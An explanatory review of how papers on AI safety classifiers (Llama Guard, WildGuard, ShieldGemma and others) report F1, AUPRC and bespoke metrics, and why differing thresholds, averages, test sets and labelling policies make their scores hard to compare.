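# Incomparable metrics in papers on AI safety classifiers

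## What a safety classifier outputs and how its errors are counted

A safety classifier is a model that labels a prompt to a large language model, or the language model's response, as safe or unsafe. Developers also call it a guardrail model, a guard model or a moderation model. A paper that introduces one usually ranks it against earlier classifiers on public test sets, by a score such as F1 or the area under the precision-recall curve. These scores depend on how annotators labelled the test data, where the authors set the cut-off between safe and unsafe, and how they averaged their results. Authors make these choices differently but often use the same names for the resulting scores, so an F1 of 85 in one paper and 80 in another may not show which classifier is better.

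OpenAI, Google's Jigsaw unit, Meta, NVIDIA, the Allen Institute for AI and many university groups have built such classifiers. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes OpenAI's moderation system and who needs one. Model providers want assurance that their models will not produce content their policies forbid. Their customers want control over content when the use is sensitive, as in education, or when they have a brand to protect. Researchers also use classifiers to filter training data and to grade the responses of other models.

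A classifier can check the user's prompt before it reaches the language model and block it, or check the model's response and hold it back. In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) tried both at once in a simulated chat, replacing the language model's answer with a refusal whenever their classifier flagged the prompt or the response. This filter reduced the open model Tulu-2's rate of compliance with 2,000 harmful jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards) from 79.8% to 2.4%. Refusals of 250 harmless prompts rose only from none to one (0.4%).

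A classifier that judges responses may read the response alone or together with the prompt, and the choice can change the right answer. A harmful question is an unsafe prompt, but the exchange is safe if the reply is responsible. Some classifiers, including WildGuard, have the third task of detecting whether the response is a refusal. *GuardReasoner* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) counts harmful items as positives in the two harm tasks and refusals as positives in the third. Below, a positive is an unsafe item.

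*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes Meta's classifier of the same name, a language model with seven billion parameters. Meta fine-tuned it on prompts that contain a list of unsafe categories, a conversation, and an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the assistant's. The model generates the word "safe" or "unsafe" and, after "unsafe", a second line with the codes of the violated categories. The probability of "unsafe" as the first word serves as the score, and an item counts as unsafe if its score is at or above a threshold.

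OpenAI's moderation service returns a probability for each of its categories, and Inan and colleagues used the highest as the overall score. Microsoft's Azure service returns a severity from 0 to 6 for each category. When Inan and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to act as a classifier, it returned a label without a probability. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes a small model that makes several predictions, including the type of harm and the jailbreak strategy, and combines them into a verdict using fixed rules.

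### Errors at one threshold

Suppose a test set holds 1,000 prompts, 100 of them unsafe. At its threshold, a classifier flags 90 of the unsafe prompts and 45 of the safe ones. That gives 90 true positives (TP), 10 false negatives (FN), 45 false positives (FP) and 855 true negatives (TN). These four confusion counts determine every measure computed at a single threshold.

| Measure | Meaning | Formula | Value |
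|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | share of all items that are unsafe | (TP + FN) / all | 100 / 1,000 = 0.100 |
| Recall | share of unsafe items caught | TP / (TP + FN) | 90 / 100 = 0.900 |
| False positive rate (FPR) | share of safe items wrongly flagged | FP / (FP + TN) | 45 / 900 = 0.050 |
| Precision | share of flagged items that are unsafe | TP / (TP + FP) | 90 / 135 = 0.667 |
| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 180 / 235 = 0.766 |
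| Accuracy | share of all items classified correctly | (TP + TN) / all | 945 / 1,000 = 0.945 |

A third of the flagged prompts are harmless even though the FPR is only 5%, because safe prompts outnumber unsafe ones nine to one. Accuracy is high, but it would still be 0.900 if the classifier flagged nothing. *CHILLGuard* (2026), which introduces a classifier for Chinese, cites this weakness of accuracy on imbalanced data as its reason for preferring F1.

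F1 does not determine the operating point, the pair of recall and FPR that a threshold produces. A classifier that caught 70 of the unsafe prompts and raised 13 false alarms would have an F1 of 0.765, almost the same as 0.766, though it would miss three times as many unsafe prompts. F1 also leaves out true negatives. If the test set gained 10,000 more safe prompts and the classifier passed every one, the FPR would drop from 5% to 0.4%, but F1 would not change.

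F1 also depends on which class the authors treat as positive. The same 1,000 decisions give an F1 of 1,710 / 1,765, or 0.969, when the safe prompts are the positives. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) work through a similar case in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, where one table of counts yields an F1 of 0.727 or 0.984. They conclude that authors must state the positive class with every F1 value.

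### Curves over all thresholds

Lowering the threshold catches more unsafe items but also flags more safe ones. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting recall against FPR at every threshold. The area under it, ROC-AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe item scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counting as half.

The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall, and AUPRC is the area under it. The usual estimate is average precision. It runs down the distinct scores from the highest and adds up the precision at each step, weighted by the gain in recall:

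AP = Σ (Rₘ − Rₘ₋₁) × Pₘ

where Pₘ and Rₘ are precision and recall at the m-th threshold and R₀ is zero.

A example with five prompts, two of them unsafe, shows how AUPRC, computed here as average precision (AP), differs from ROC-AUC. One classifier ranks the prompts, from highest score to lowest, as unsafe, safe, safe, unsafe, safe. Precision is 1 at the first unsafe prompt and 2/4 at the second, and each adds half of the recall, so AP is 0.75. A second classifier ranks them as safe, unsafe, unsafe, safe, safe. Its AP is half of 1/2 plus half of 2/3, or 0.58. Both classifiers have a ROC-AUC of 0.67 because each ranks the unsafe prompt above the safe one in four of the six possible pairs. AUPRC gives more weight to whether the highest-scored prompts are unsafe. It also changes with prevalence, as precision and F1 do. Recall, FPR and ROC-AUC stay the same when prevalence changes, provided the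 distribution of scores within each class does not change.

Neither area describes the decisions a user would get from the classifier, since those are made at a single threshold. In *AEGIS*, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2024) measured OpenAI's moderation service on their own test set and found an AUPRC of 0.895 but an F1 of 0.34. The service mostly scored unsafe items above safe ones, but its threshold was poorly suited to that test set. The best classifier by AUPRC can also differ from the best by F1. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Qwen3Guard has the highest average AUPRC of the classifiers compared, but three others exceed its overall F1 of 82.75, and the paper's own model has the highest at 84.91.

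### The test sets that recur

Eight test sets appear again and again in this literature.

- ToxicChat is a collection of 10,166 real user prompts from an online demo of the chatbot Vicuna, of which Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *ToxicChat*, labelled 7.1% toxic.
- The OpenAI Moderation set has 1,680 text samples, some from web pages and some machine-written, which Markov and colleagues released with labels for OpenAI's own categories.
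- WildGuardTest started from 1,725 pairs of synthetic prompts and model responses, both plain and adversarial, and Rao and colleagues had three people label each pair for all three tasks.
- Aegis is NVIDIA's set of human-labelled prompts and dialogues; its test part has 1,199 items, including 148 with the label "Needs Caution", which a user of the set must count as either safe or unsafe.
- *HarmBench* (2024) is a benchmark for automated attacks on language models, and authors of classifier papers reuse its prompts and the responses to them.
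- SimpleSafetyTests consists of 100 handwritten prompts in five areas of severe harm, all of which, according to Vidgen, Scherrer and colleagues (2023), in *SimpleSafetyTests*, nearly every language model should refuse.
- BeaverTails has 333,963 labelled question-answer pairs, about 55% of them unsafe, and Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *BeaverTails*, had annotators judge each pair as a whole.
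- XSTest, by Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, contains 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast; Rao and colleagues later added model responses.

Most of these sets date from 2022 to 2024 and remain in use. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) uses most of them. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) uses ToxicChat, the WildGuard data and Aegis 2.0, a successor to Aegis.

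### Bespoke metrics and the conditions for comparison

A bespoke metric is a score, threshold rule or average that one paper defines for itself, or a metric with a standard name that a paper defines in a non-standard way.

Some metrics are incomparable because a paper measures a new quantity and gives it a new name. Lin and colleagues introduced "jailbreaking recall", the percentage of jailbreak prompts that a classifier flags as toxic. ToxDectRoberta, an older toxicity model, caught 22.4% of the toxic prompts but only 8.1% of the jailbreaks, a difference that overall recall alone doesn't show. Readers can't compare jailbreaking recall with results from a paper that doesn't report it, but the unfamiliar name at least prompts them to look up the definition.

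In the other form, which is easier to miss, a paper keeps a metric's usual name but changes the quantity it refers to. The same ToxicChat paper reports an F1 calculated only on the part of the test set that people had annotated, which leaves out thousands of prompts that an automatic filter had judged almost certainly harmless. Lin and colleagues expected the omission to have little or no effect. That is plausible for a classifier that flags few prompts, but less so for one like HateBERT, whose precision on the remaining prompts was 6.3%. A model that wrongly flags so many prompts would probably raise more false alarms among the omitted ones.

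*GLiGuard* reports macro-averaged F1 and credits the protocol to WildGuard. Macro-averaged F1 usually means the plain average of the F1 for the unsafe class and the F1 for the safe class. In the 1,000-prompt example it would be 0.867, compared with 0.766 for the unsafe class alone. Rao and colleagues say only "F1 scores", but their numbers appear to be for the unsafe class. They report an F1 of 12.1 out of 100 for OpenAI's service on the WildGuardTest prompts. A classifier that misses nearly everything unsafe still gets a respectable F1 on the safe class, so an average of the two could hardly be that low.

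AUPRC figures in the same table can be calculated over different sets of items. For the results by harm category on outside taxonomies, Inan and colleagues scored Llama Guard against all other items, including those that were unsafe in some other way. They dropped those other unsafe items when scoring competing services, because the services' categories did not match the test's. They warn that this can produce optimistic results, so the difference favoured the competitors. AUPRC also depends on how software calculates it. Baygin and colleagues took one set of scores, rounded to seven distinct values, and got 0.230 from average precision and 0.412 from joining the points of the curve with straight lines, and a paper could report either number as AUPRC.

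Two published scores are comparable only if they were computed with the same data, labels, threshold rule and formula. Papers that name the same test set may still use different data. Ghosh and colleagues report an F1 of 0.62 for Llama Guard on the Aegis test, and Rao and colleagues report 0.741. Ghosh and colleagues scored 1,199 items, many of them dialogues. Rao and colleagues used Aegis as a test of prompts, and Liu and colleagues count 359 items in that version. The two papers may also have differed in how they treated the "Needs Caution" label and what instructions they gave Llama Guard, so we can't tell from the scores alone which of these differences caused the gap.

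Sometimes two reported scores differ only because they use different formulas, and a reader can convert one to the other. On SimpleSafetyTests, Ghosh and colleagues report an accuracy of 87% for Llama Guard, while Rao and colleagues report an F1 of 93.0. Every prompt in that set is unsafe, so false positives cannot occur, accuracy equals recall, and F1 reduces to 2 × recall / (1 + recall). A recall of 0.87 gives an F1 of 0.930, so both scores mean that Llama Guard flagged 87 of the 100 prompts as unsafe.

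## Which metrics the papers report and why they differ

F1 is the most common headline metric in papers on safety classifiers, but papers also report about a dozen others, either alongside F1 or instead of it. The earliest papers from developers (Markov et al., 2022; Inan et al., 2023) lead with AUPRC. Most later authors prefer F1, and several in 2026 added their own measures.

Google's *ShieldGemma* (2024), which describes classifiers with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, reports AUPRC and optimal F1, the highest F1 that any threshold gives on the test data. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests 19 classifiers on items generated from more than 150 safety policies and reports F1, recall and FPR. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) ranks ten classifiers by accuracy. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026)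 uses F1 to compare 18 classifiers on prompts, final answers and the reasoning that some models write before answering.

Three papers present new classifiers and report metrics beyond the usual ones. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu et al., 2026) adds a measure of whether a classifier's confidence matches its accuracy. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu et al., 2026) scores image classifiers on whether they change their verdict when the policy changes. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu et al., 2026) presents a classifier that checks AI agents' actions before the agents carry them out, and reports a "Safety Rate".

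Developers of deployed systems use still other measures. OpenAI's technical report on gpt-oss-safeguard (2025), an open model that reads a policy its user writes, reports multi-policy accuracy first. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports how well a guarded model resisted human attackers and how many more real requests it refused.

| Paper | Year | Headline metric | Threshold | Average |
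|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markov and colleagues (OpenAI moderation) | 2022 | AUPRC | none needed | each category separately |
| Inan and colleagues (Llama Guard) | 2023 | AUPRC | none needed | each test set separately |
| Ghosh and colleagues (Aegis) | 2024 | AUPRC and F1 | none for AUPRC; default label for F1 | each test set separately |
| *ShieldGemma* | 2024 | optimal F1 and AUPRC | best one on the test data | mean of two public sets |
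| Han, Rao and colleagues (WildGuard) | 2024 | F1 | label the model generates | mean over public sets |
| Liu and colleagues (GuardReasoner) | 2025 | F1 | label the model generates | weighted by number of items |
| Kang and colleagues (Poly-Guard) | 2025 | F1, recall, FPR | label the classifier returns | each domain separately |
| Young | 2025 | accuracy | label parsed from the output | all 1,445 prompts pooled |
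| OpenAI (gpt-oss-safeguard) | 2025 | multi-policy accuracy | label the model generates | all items pooled |
| Anthropic (Constitutional Classifiers) | 2025 | resistance to attackers, added refusals | one operating point | none |
| *GLiGuard* | 2026 | macro-averaged F1 | fixed rules | mean over classes |
| Pham and colleagues (UniGuard) | 2026 | F1 and calibration error | more probable label | mean of three test sets |
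| Song and colleagues (PolicyShiftGuard) | 2026 | accuracy, F1, Policy Shift Score | label the model generates | mean of two splits |
| Lin and colleagues (DreamGuard) | 2026 | F1, Safety Rate, FPR | set on safe examples from one benchmark | each benchmark separately |
| Wu and colleagues (TRACE) | 2026 | F1 | label the model generates | each stage separately |

Few of these papers show how uncertain their scores are. Aegis, ShieldGemma, Poly-Guard and TRACE give neither intervals nor confusion counts for their main results. Young gives 95% intervals from resampling the test prompts 10,000 times. The leading model, Qwen3Guard-8B, has an accuracy of 85.3%, with an interval from 83.4% to 87.1%. Song and colleagues ran most models several times on the same images and report standard deviations, which they say are not confidence intervals. Many of these deviations are zero because the model gave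 the same answers in every run, but its score could still change with a different sample of images.

Readers can sometimes calculate the missing counts. Young's test has 935 prompts that a classifier should refuse and 510 that it should allow. Qwen3Guard-8B correctly judged 82.0% of the first group and 91.2% of the second, which gives about 767 true positives, 168 false negatives, 45 false positives and 465 true negatives, and an F1 of 0.878.

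### Measures with new names

Multi-policy accuracy is stricter than ordinary accuracy. The model receives several policies at once, and an item counts as correct only if the verdict under every policy is right. A model that is right 90% of the time on each of five policies would score 59% if its errors were independent. The score therefore falls as the number of policies rises, and two results are comparable only if that number is the same.

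The Policy Shift Score (PSS) also requires several correct answers at once. Song and colleagues built 2,000 test items from 265 images by pairing each image with different policies. A picture of wine, for instance, breaks a halal policy but not one that forbids only offensive gestures. They group the items by image and type of risk, and within each group they form every pair of items whose correct verdicts differ. A pair counts as correct only if the model judges both items correctly.

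PSS = (1/N) × Σ (cᵢ / fᵢ)

Here N is the number of groups with at least one such pair, fᵢ is the number of pairs in group i, and cᵢ is the number of those pairs the model gets right. Suppose two policies forbid an image and a third allows it, which makes two pairs. A model that blocks the image under only one of the first two policies and allows it under the third gets 1/2 for the group.

A model that always blocks or always passes has a PSS of zero, while tossing a coin for each verdict would give 25% on average. By contrast, blocking everything gives an F1 of 66.7 if half the items are unsafe. On the policies that resemble PolicyShiftGuard's training policies, the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-VL-3B has an F1 of 65.9, an accuracy of 50.0% and a PSS of 2.0. Its verdicts hardly depended on the policy, which would not have been clear from F1 alone.

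The Safety Rate in the DreamGuard paper is the same metric as recall. Lin, Yu and colleagues define it as the share of unsafe trajectories (full sequences of an agent's observations and actions) in which the classifier intervenes at least once. Their formula for recall, which they give a few lines later as part of F1, uses the same counts.

In the paper's live test with a working agent, however, "Safety Rate" must mean something else, because it is 18.75% (9 of 48 unsafe cases) even with no guardrail to intervene. In those 9 cases, the agent probably did no harm on its own. DreamGuard's 72.92% (35 of 48) may include such cases too, so it isn't comparable with the recall in the paper's other tests. The next best guardrail reached 32 of 48.

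Young proposes that evaluators judge classifiers mainly by how well they generalise, and measures this by the drop in accuracy from 1,300 prompts in public datasets to 145 newly written ("novel") ones. The two sets also differ in prevalence, since about 62% of the public prompts are harmful, against 93% of the novel ones. A classifier that labelled every prompt safe would be unaffected by novelty, but its accuracy would still drop 31.6 points, from 38.5% to 6.9%. Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy fell from 91.0% to 33.8%, which is too large a drop for the difference in prevalence to explain. It caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts and at most 36% of the harmful novel ones.

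Anthropic's figures for its deployed safeguards come from real traffic, where nobody has labelled every request. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the follow-up *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a refusal rate of 0.05%. Nearly all real requests are harmless, so these figures approximate an FPR. They don't measure recall. For that, both papers rely on hours of attempted attacks by people, and the number of successful attacks depends on the attackers' skill and time.

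### Old names with several meanings

Solanke (2026), in *AISafetyBenchExplorer*, looked for conflicting metric definitions in a catalogue of 195 AI safety benchmarks released between 2018 and 2026. One sheet of the catalogue describes the benchmarks, and another lists each metric's formula, how evaluators compute it and how it departs from the standard definition. Solanke then grouped metrics with similar names and rated how misleading it would be to compare them by name alone.

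| Name | Some of the quantities it covers | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | correct moderation labels; correct answers to factual questions; obedience to explicit rules | high |
| F1 | an average over moderation classes; harm detection in WildGuard's data; detection of unsupported claims | high |
| Safety score | withholding forbidden information; safety tailored to individual students; a weighted score for medical safety | very high |
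| Refusal rate | refusing harmful requests; refusing harmless ones; declining to answer when unsure | very high |
| Attack success | share of attacks that work; the same with repeated strategies removed; severity of the harm | very high |
| Composite score | several metrics combined with equal, unequal or conditional weights | very high |

The name "refusal rate" can badly mislead readers, since a high value is good on a benchmark of harmful requests and bad on a benchmark of harmless ones. "Accuracy" is less likely to mislead, because few readers would compare a moderation model's accuracy with a chatbot's accuracy on trivia questions. The different uses of "F1" matter more here, because a paper on one classifier could easily report F1 averaged over classes on one benchmark next to F1 for the unsafe class on another.

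Solanke also found the reverse problem: several names for nearly the same measurement. The benchmark NESSiE has one score for withholding forbidden information, one for providing permitted information, and one for doing both in a matched pair of cases. All three come from the same keyword matching, so they are not independent pieces of evidence. The joint score is still useful because a model that always refuses scores zero on it, as it does on PSS.

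The catalogue shows that conflicting definitions exist, but not how common they are. Solanke did not use a program to count how often a name recurs with a different definition, and acknowledges that doing so would strengthen the argument.

### Reasons for using different metrics

Some classifiers return only a label, but a precision-recall curve requires a score. Kang and colleagues give this as their reason for omitting AUPRC, naming Microsoft's and Amazon's services as examples. Ghosh and colleagues had the same problem with their largest model, so they report no AUPRC for it, although its F1 of 0.89 is the best on their own test set. Omitting AUPRC is reasonable in a table that must include every product, although the severity levels from Microsoft's Azure service could still produce a coarse curve.

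Kang and colleagues' second reason is weaker. They argue that the probability a language model assigns to a word such as "unsafe" may not be a calibrated estimate of risk, but AUPRC doesn't require calibration. It depends only on the order in which the scores place the items, so halving every score would leave it unchanged. Kang and colleagues also say that their choice of metrics follows the literature, but one of the three works they cite for this, ShieldGemma, reports AUPRC.

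A second legitimate reason metrics differ is that the relative harm of misses and false alarms depends on the application. A children's service may prefer many false alarms to one missed prompt, while a tool for security researchers may be useless if it blocks ordinary questions. F1 doesn't account for these preferences. The two classifiers in the previous section's 1,000-prompt example had almost equal F1 scores, but if one miss counts as ten false alarms, their error totals are 145 and 313.

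The published results show that this is a practical problem. In Kang and colleagues' table of 12 domains and subdomains, the classifier with the highest F1 also has the highest recall in only three. On items based on the EU's data protection law, WildGuard has the best recall, 90.2%, but its F1 of 66.4 is 15 points below MDJudge 2's, which is the highest. Wu and colleagues found that ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 2 mostly err by blocking safe text, while Llama Guard 4 and WildGuard mostly err by passing unsafe text. Readers differ in which of these errors matters more to them, and an author doesn't know each reader's priorities. That is a good reason to publish recall and FPR together instead of a single number chosen by the author.

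Pham and colleagues report expected calibration error because operators may use a classifier's confidence, as well as its verdict, to decide whether to block an item, pass it or send it to a person. The metric sorts items into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its share of correct verdicts. A bin with 95% average confidence and 70% accuracy has an error of 25 points. Every public classifier they tested had an overall error above 30 points on at least one of three unfamiliar kinds of input, such as records of an agent's actions.

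Papers that report calibration error should also report F1 or recall, because a classifier can be perfectly calibrated and still miss every unsafe prompt. For example, if 10% of prompts are unsafe, a classifier that labels every prompt safe with 90% confidence has a calibration error of zero.

Wu and colleagues asked whether classifiers can point to the words that make a text unsafe. Their TokenF1 measures the overlap between the words in a classifier's explanation and the evidence marked in the text. YuFeng-XGuard-8B has an F1 of 88.27 for its verdicts on prompts but a TokenF1 of only 11.68. The length of the explanations may account for part of the difference. A 100-word explanation that quotes all 10 words of the marked evidence, with no other overlap, would score 18, so a low TokenF1 does not show that the classifier missed the evidence.

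A warning is too late if an agent has already deleted the files, so Lin, Yu and colleagues report the share of unsafe trajectories in which the first intervention comes before the first hazardous step. On a benchmark of security risks, DreamGuard intervened in 77.2% of unsafe trajectories, but before the first hazardous step in only 34.8%. Some of the remaining interventions came at that step, in time to stop it, and others may have come later, but the two measures do not distinguish these cases. A guard can also intervene early by raising alarms constantly. A version of DreamGuard without its first training stage intervened early in 63.0% of unsafe trajectories, but also flagged 92.0% of the safe ones.

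### Choosing a flattering measure

Authors with several defensible metrics can often put forward the one on which their own model does best. For example, on policies unlike those used in training, PolicyShiftGuard-7B scores lower than Google's Gemini-3-Flash-Preview on accuracy (69.9% against 78.3%) and F1 (67.0 against 74.2) but higher on PSS (70.4 against 55.9). Averaged over both halves of the test, PolicyShiftGuard-7B leads by 3.9 points on accuracy and 21.5 on PSS.

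Song and colleagues designed PSS and also trained their model on matched pairs of policies, using a loss that pushes the two verdicts apart. PSS is built from such pairs, so the model's good score is unsurprising. This overlap need not be deceptive, since the project's purpose was to make a model that follows a changed policy. But the model's lead on PSS shows how well the training achieved that purpose, and would be a poor estimate of its advantage in general moderation.

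Other papers emphasise different metrics on different test sets. Lin, Yu and colleagues highlight DreamGuard's Safety Rate on AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents, where it leads by 0.3 points. Its F1 there ranks third, and its FPR of 29.4% is the second highest of seven. On the security benchmark, they highlight its F1, which is the best, though another classifier has a higher Safety Rate.

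Ghosh and colleagues write that their models beat the base models on all three test sets "either in AUPRC or F1 scores", so a model needs to lead on only one of the two measures. But one of their Llama Guard variants scores slightly below the original on both measures on OpenAI's test set. The abstract of *ShieldGemma* reports a 4.3-point lead over WildGuard, which comes from comparing an optimal F1 with an F1 at a fixed threshold.

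This is evidence that authors emphasised favourable results, but not that they hid bad ones, since the less favourable numbers are in the papers' own tables. Showing that authors chose metrics after seeing which ones favoured them would require their plans from before the experiments, or the results they left out.

Self-interest doesn't explain all of the variety either. Kang and colleagues, Wu and colleagues, and Young compared other developers' classifiers and had no new model to promote, but they chose different sets of measures. Young's choice of accuracy produces an odd ranking because 935 of the 1,445 prompts are harmful. A program that flagged every prompt would have an accuracy of 64.7% and place fourth, ahead of seven of the ten classifiers.

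## What counts as unsafe in each test

Even if every paper reported F1 at the same threshold and with the same kind of average, their scores couldn't be compared, because the test sets define "unsafe" differently. F1 measures agreement with a set of labels, and each test's labels follow its own policy, a statement of what the test's makers consider unacceptable. This is the strongest objection to blaming metrics for the confusion.

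The same text can be safe or unsafe depending on the policy. In some of Llama Guard's training examples, Inan and colleagues kept the text the same but removed every category it violated from the model's list of unsafe categories, and changed the correct answer from "unsafe" to "safe".

*CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from JailJudge, a set of labelled jailbreak conversations. A user asks how to treat diabetes with cinnamon and raw eggs, and the chatbot explains how. JailJudge labels the answer safe. Suleymanov and colleagues consider it unsafe because the industry consortium MLCommons has a policy against presenting false information as fact. A classifier that flags the answer therefore produces a false positive under JailJudge's label but a true positive under the MLCommons policy.

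Annotators who share a policy also disagree, and the rule for settling their disagreements affects the labels. Lin and colleagues had four researchers label ToxicChat and counted a prompt as toxic only if at least three of them agreed. A prompt that split them two against two is therefore labeled safe, and flagging it lowers a classifier's precision.

A yes-or-no label also doesn't show how bad an item is. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79% rely mainly or entirely on binary outcomes. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels. Evaluators must count Qwen3Guard's middle verdict, "controversial", as either safe or unsafe, as they must with the "Needs Caution" label in Aegis.

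### From many categories to one label

Many classifiers score each category of harm separately, and many test sets label items by category too. Inan and colleagues used three methods to turn these scores and labels into a binary test.

- **Maximum over categories.** The highest category score becomes the item's overall score, ŷ = max(ŷ₁, …, ŷₙ). An item is positive if it is unsafe in any way, and the classifier gets credit even if it chose the wrong category.
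- **One against all.** Only items in one category, such as weapons, are positive. All others are negative, including those that are unsafe for a different reason.
- **One against benign.** The positives are the same, but the evaluator drops items that are unsafe for a different reason, so that only safe items remain as negatives.

Suppose a classifier has two categories, violence and weapons, and flags anything that scores 0.5 or more.

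| Prompt | Test label | Violence score | Weapons score | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: buying an unregistered pistol | weapons | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| B: owning a banned rifle in secret | weapons | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| C: threatening a neighbour with a gun | violence | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| D: attacking a rival with a knife | violence | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| E: cleaning a hunting rifle | safe | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
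| F: the rules of chess | safe | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The same scores and the same F1 formula then give three results. The last two rows test the weapons category.

| Method | Positives | Negatives | True positives | False positives | F1 | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum over categories | A, B, C, D | E, F | 4 | 1 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| One against all | A, B | C, D, E, F | 2 | 3 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
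| One against benign | A, B | E, F | 2 | 1 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Prompts C and D account for the whole difference between the last two rows. They are hard negatives, items outside the category that resemble items inside it. A threat with a gun is much easier to mistake for a weapons request than a question about chess. Comparing weapons requests only with benign prompts removes these cases and leaves mostly easy ones.

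Inan and colleagues used the one-against-benign method only for rival services, whose categories are fixed. They could instruct Llama Guard to look only for weapons, so it was fair to count a flag on prompt C as an error. A rival service that flagged prompt C as violence would have been correct under its own policy, but the one-against-all method could have penalised it.

Llama Guard's rivals scored lower even with the easier method. On weapons prompts in Meta's test set, OpenAI's service had an AUPRC of 0.035, while Llama Guard had 0.798 on the harder version of the task. A random ranking has an AUPRC roughly equal to the prevalence, which is about 0.022 here (166 weapons prompts to 7,228 safe ones in the full dataset). OpenAI's service has no category for illegal weapons, so its near-chance score reflects OpenAI's policy more than the service's ability to detect what that policy covers.

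Later work also uses the maximum rule. *GradSafe* (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2024) cites Llama Guard for the rule when scoring OpenAI's service, and Mozilla.ai's software documentation for *DuoGuard*, a classifier with 12 categories, defines the overall score the same way. The rule penalises classifiers with broad policies. For example, one of DuoGuard's categories is intellectual property, so on a test set that doesn't treat copyright infringement as unsafe, every correct copyright flag would count as a false alarm.

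### Policies that differ between training and testing

Llama Guard and OpenAI's service each did best on the test set labelled under its own developer's policy. On Meta's prompts, Llama Guard's AUPRC was 0.945, against 0.764 for OpenAI's service. On OpenAI's test set, the service was slightly ahead, with 0.856 against 0.847. Some of Llama Guard's large lead on Meta's prompts probably comes from training on similar prompts, as well as on the same policy, because Inan and colleagues split one dataset at random into training and test parts.

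The Llama Guard paper reports results with different policy text while keeping the data, labels, metric and model weights fixed. Llama Guard's AUPRC on OpenAI's test set was 0.837 with its own categories in the input, 0.847 with OpenAI's categories, and 0.872 with OpenAI's categories plus descriptions and two to four examples for each. OpenAI's classifier scored 0.856, so which classifier scores higher depends on the policy text Llama Guard is given.

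Suleymanov and colleagues found a similar effect with CourtGuard, in which language models debate whether a response breaks a written policy. With the same underlying model, accuracy on JailJudge rose from 84.0% to 88.7% when they added OpenAI's usage policies to the MLCommons policy the debaters used.

Suleymanov and colleagues also tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. Its F1 was 0.90 on responses to jailbreak attacks that three people had labelled under the MLCommons policy. They say they expected this, since the model's instructions followed the same policy. On a sample from ToxicChat, its F1 was 0.32. It caught only 24% of the unsafe items, and the reported scores imply that about half of the items it flagged were labelled safe. The two sets also contain very different material, so the whole drop can't be attributed to the mismatch in policy. But none of the 21 systems in the same table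 had an F1 above 0.58 on ToxicChat, though many exceeded 0.85 on other sets. This suggests that ToxicChat's labels follow a standard that few of these systems apply.

In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the mismatch by relabelling 32,460 items from nine datasets, including ToxicChat, BeaverTails and Aegis 2.0. Three language models labelled each item under a single scheme of 15 categories. The models disagreed on 12,327 items (38%), which went to human annotators. Some of these disagreements were only about the category, so the models must have disagreed about whether an item was safe in fewer than 38% of cases.

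On the relabelled data, nine public classifiers had F1 scores from 25.2 to 80.2. After Mo and colleagues fine-tuned eight of them on part of it, all eight scored between 89.8 and 91.4. The smallest Llama Guard 3 went from 25.2 to 89.9. Much of the original spread seems to have reflected how well each classifier's policy happened to fit the new labels, though fine-tuning also teaches a model the style of the prompts and the expected form of the answer.

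Even with a shared policy, scores fell on new sources. Mo and colleagues kept ToxicChat and OpenAI's set out of the training data but relabelled them in the same way. On those sets, the fine-tuned Qwen3Guard-8B fell from 91.3 to 36.9 and the fine-tuned Llama Guard 3-8B from 90.5 to 66.1. A standard policy would therefore remove one cause of incomparable scores but leave others, such as the kind of text and the share of unsafe items.

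Scores also depend on the mix of categories in a test. In the part of Poly-Guard based on Instagram's rules, Kang and colleagues found an average F1 of 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for identity misrepresentation. A test with more hate speech and less identity misrepresentation would give higher scores even under the same rules.

### Several test sets called ToxicChat

ToxicChat has at least two revisions, 1123 and 0124, and papers often don't specify which one was used. Xie and colleagues found an AUPRC of 0.604 for OpenAI's service on 1123. The *ToxicChat-T5-Large Model Card*, from the dataset's developers at LMSYS, reports 0.631 on 0124. Inan and colleagues report 0.588 without naming a revision.

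These differences can't be attributed to the labels alone, because the model card refers to a version of OpenAI's service updated in January 2024. Llama Guard is a better check because its weights are public and fixed. Its AUPRC was 0.626 in Inan and colleagues' paper and 0.635 in Xie and colleagues', a small difference that the revision, the instructions or the software could explain. Mozilla.ai's *Benchmarks & Model Cards* describes a registry that records label mappings and doesn't align scores from the two revisions.

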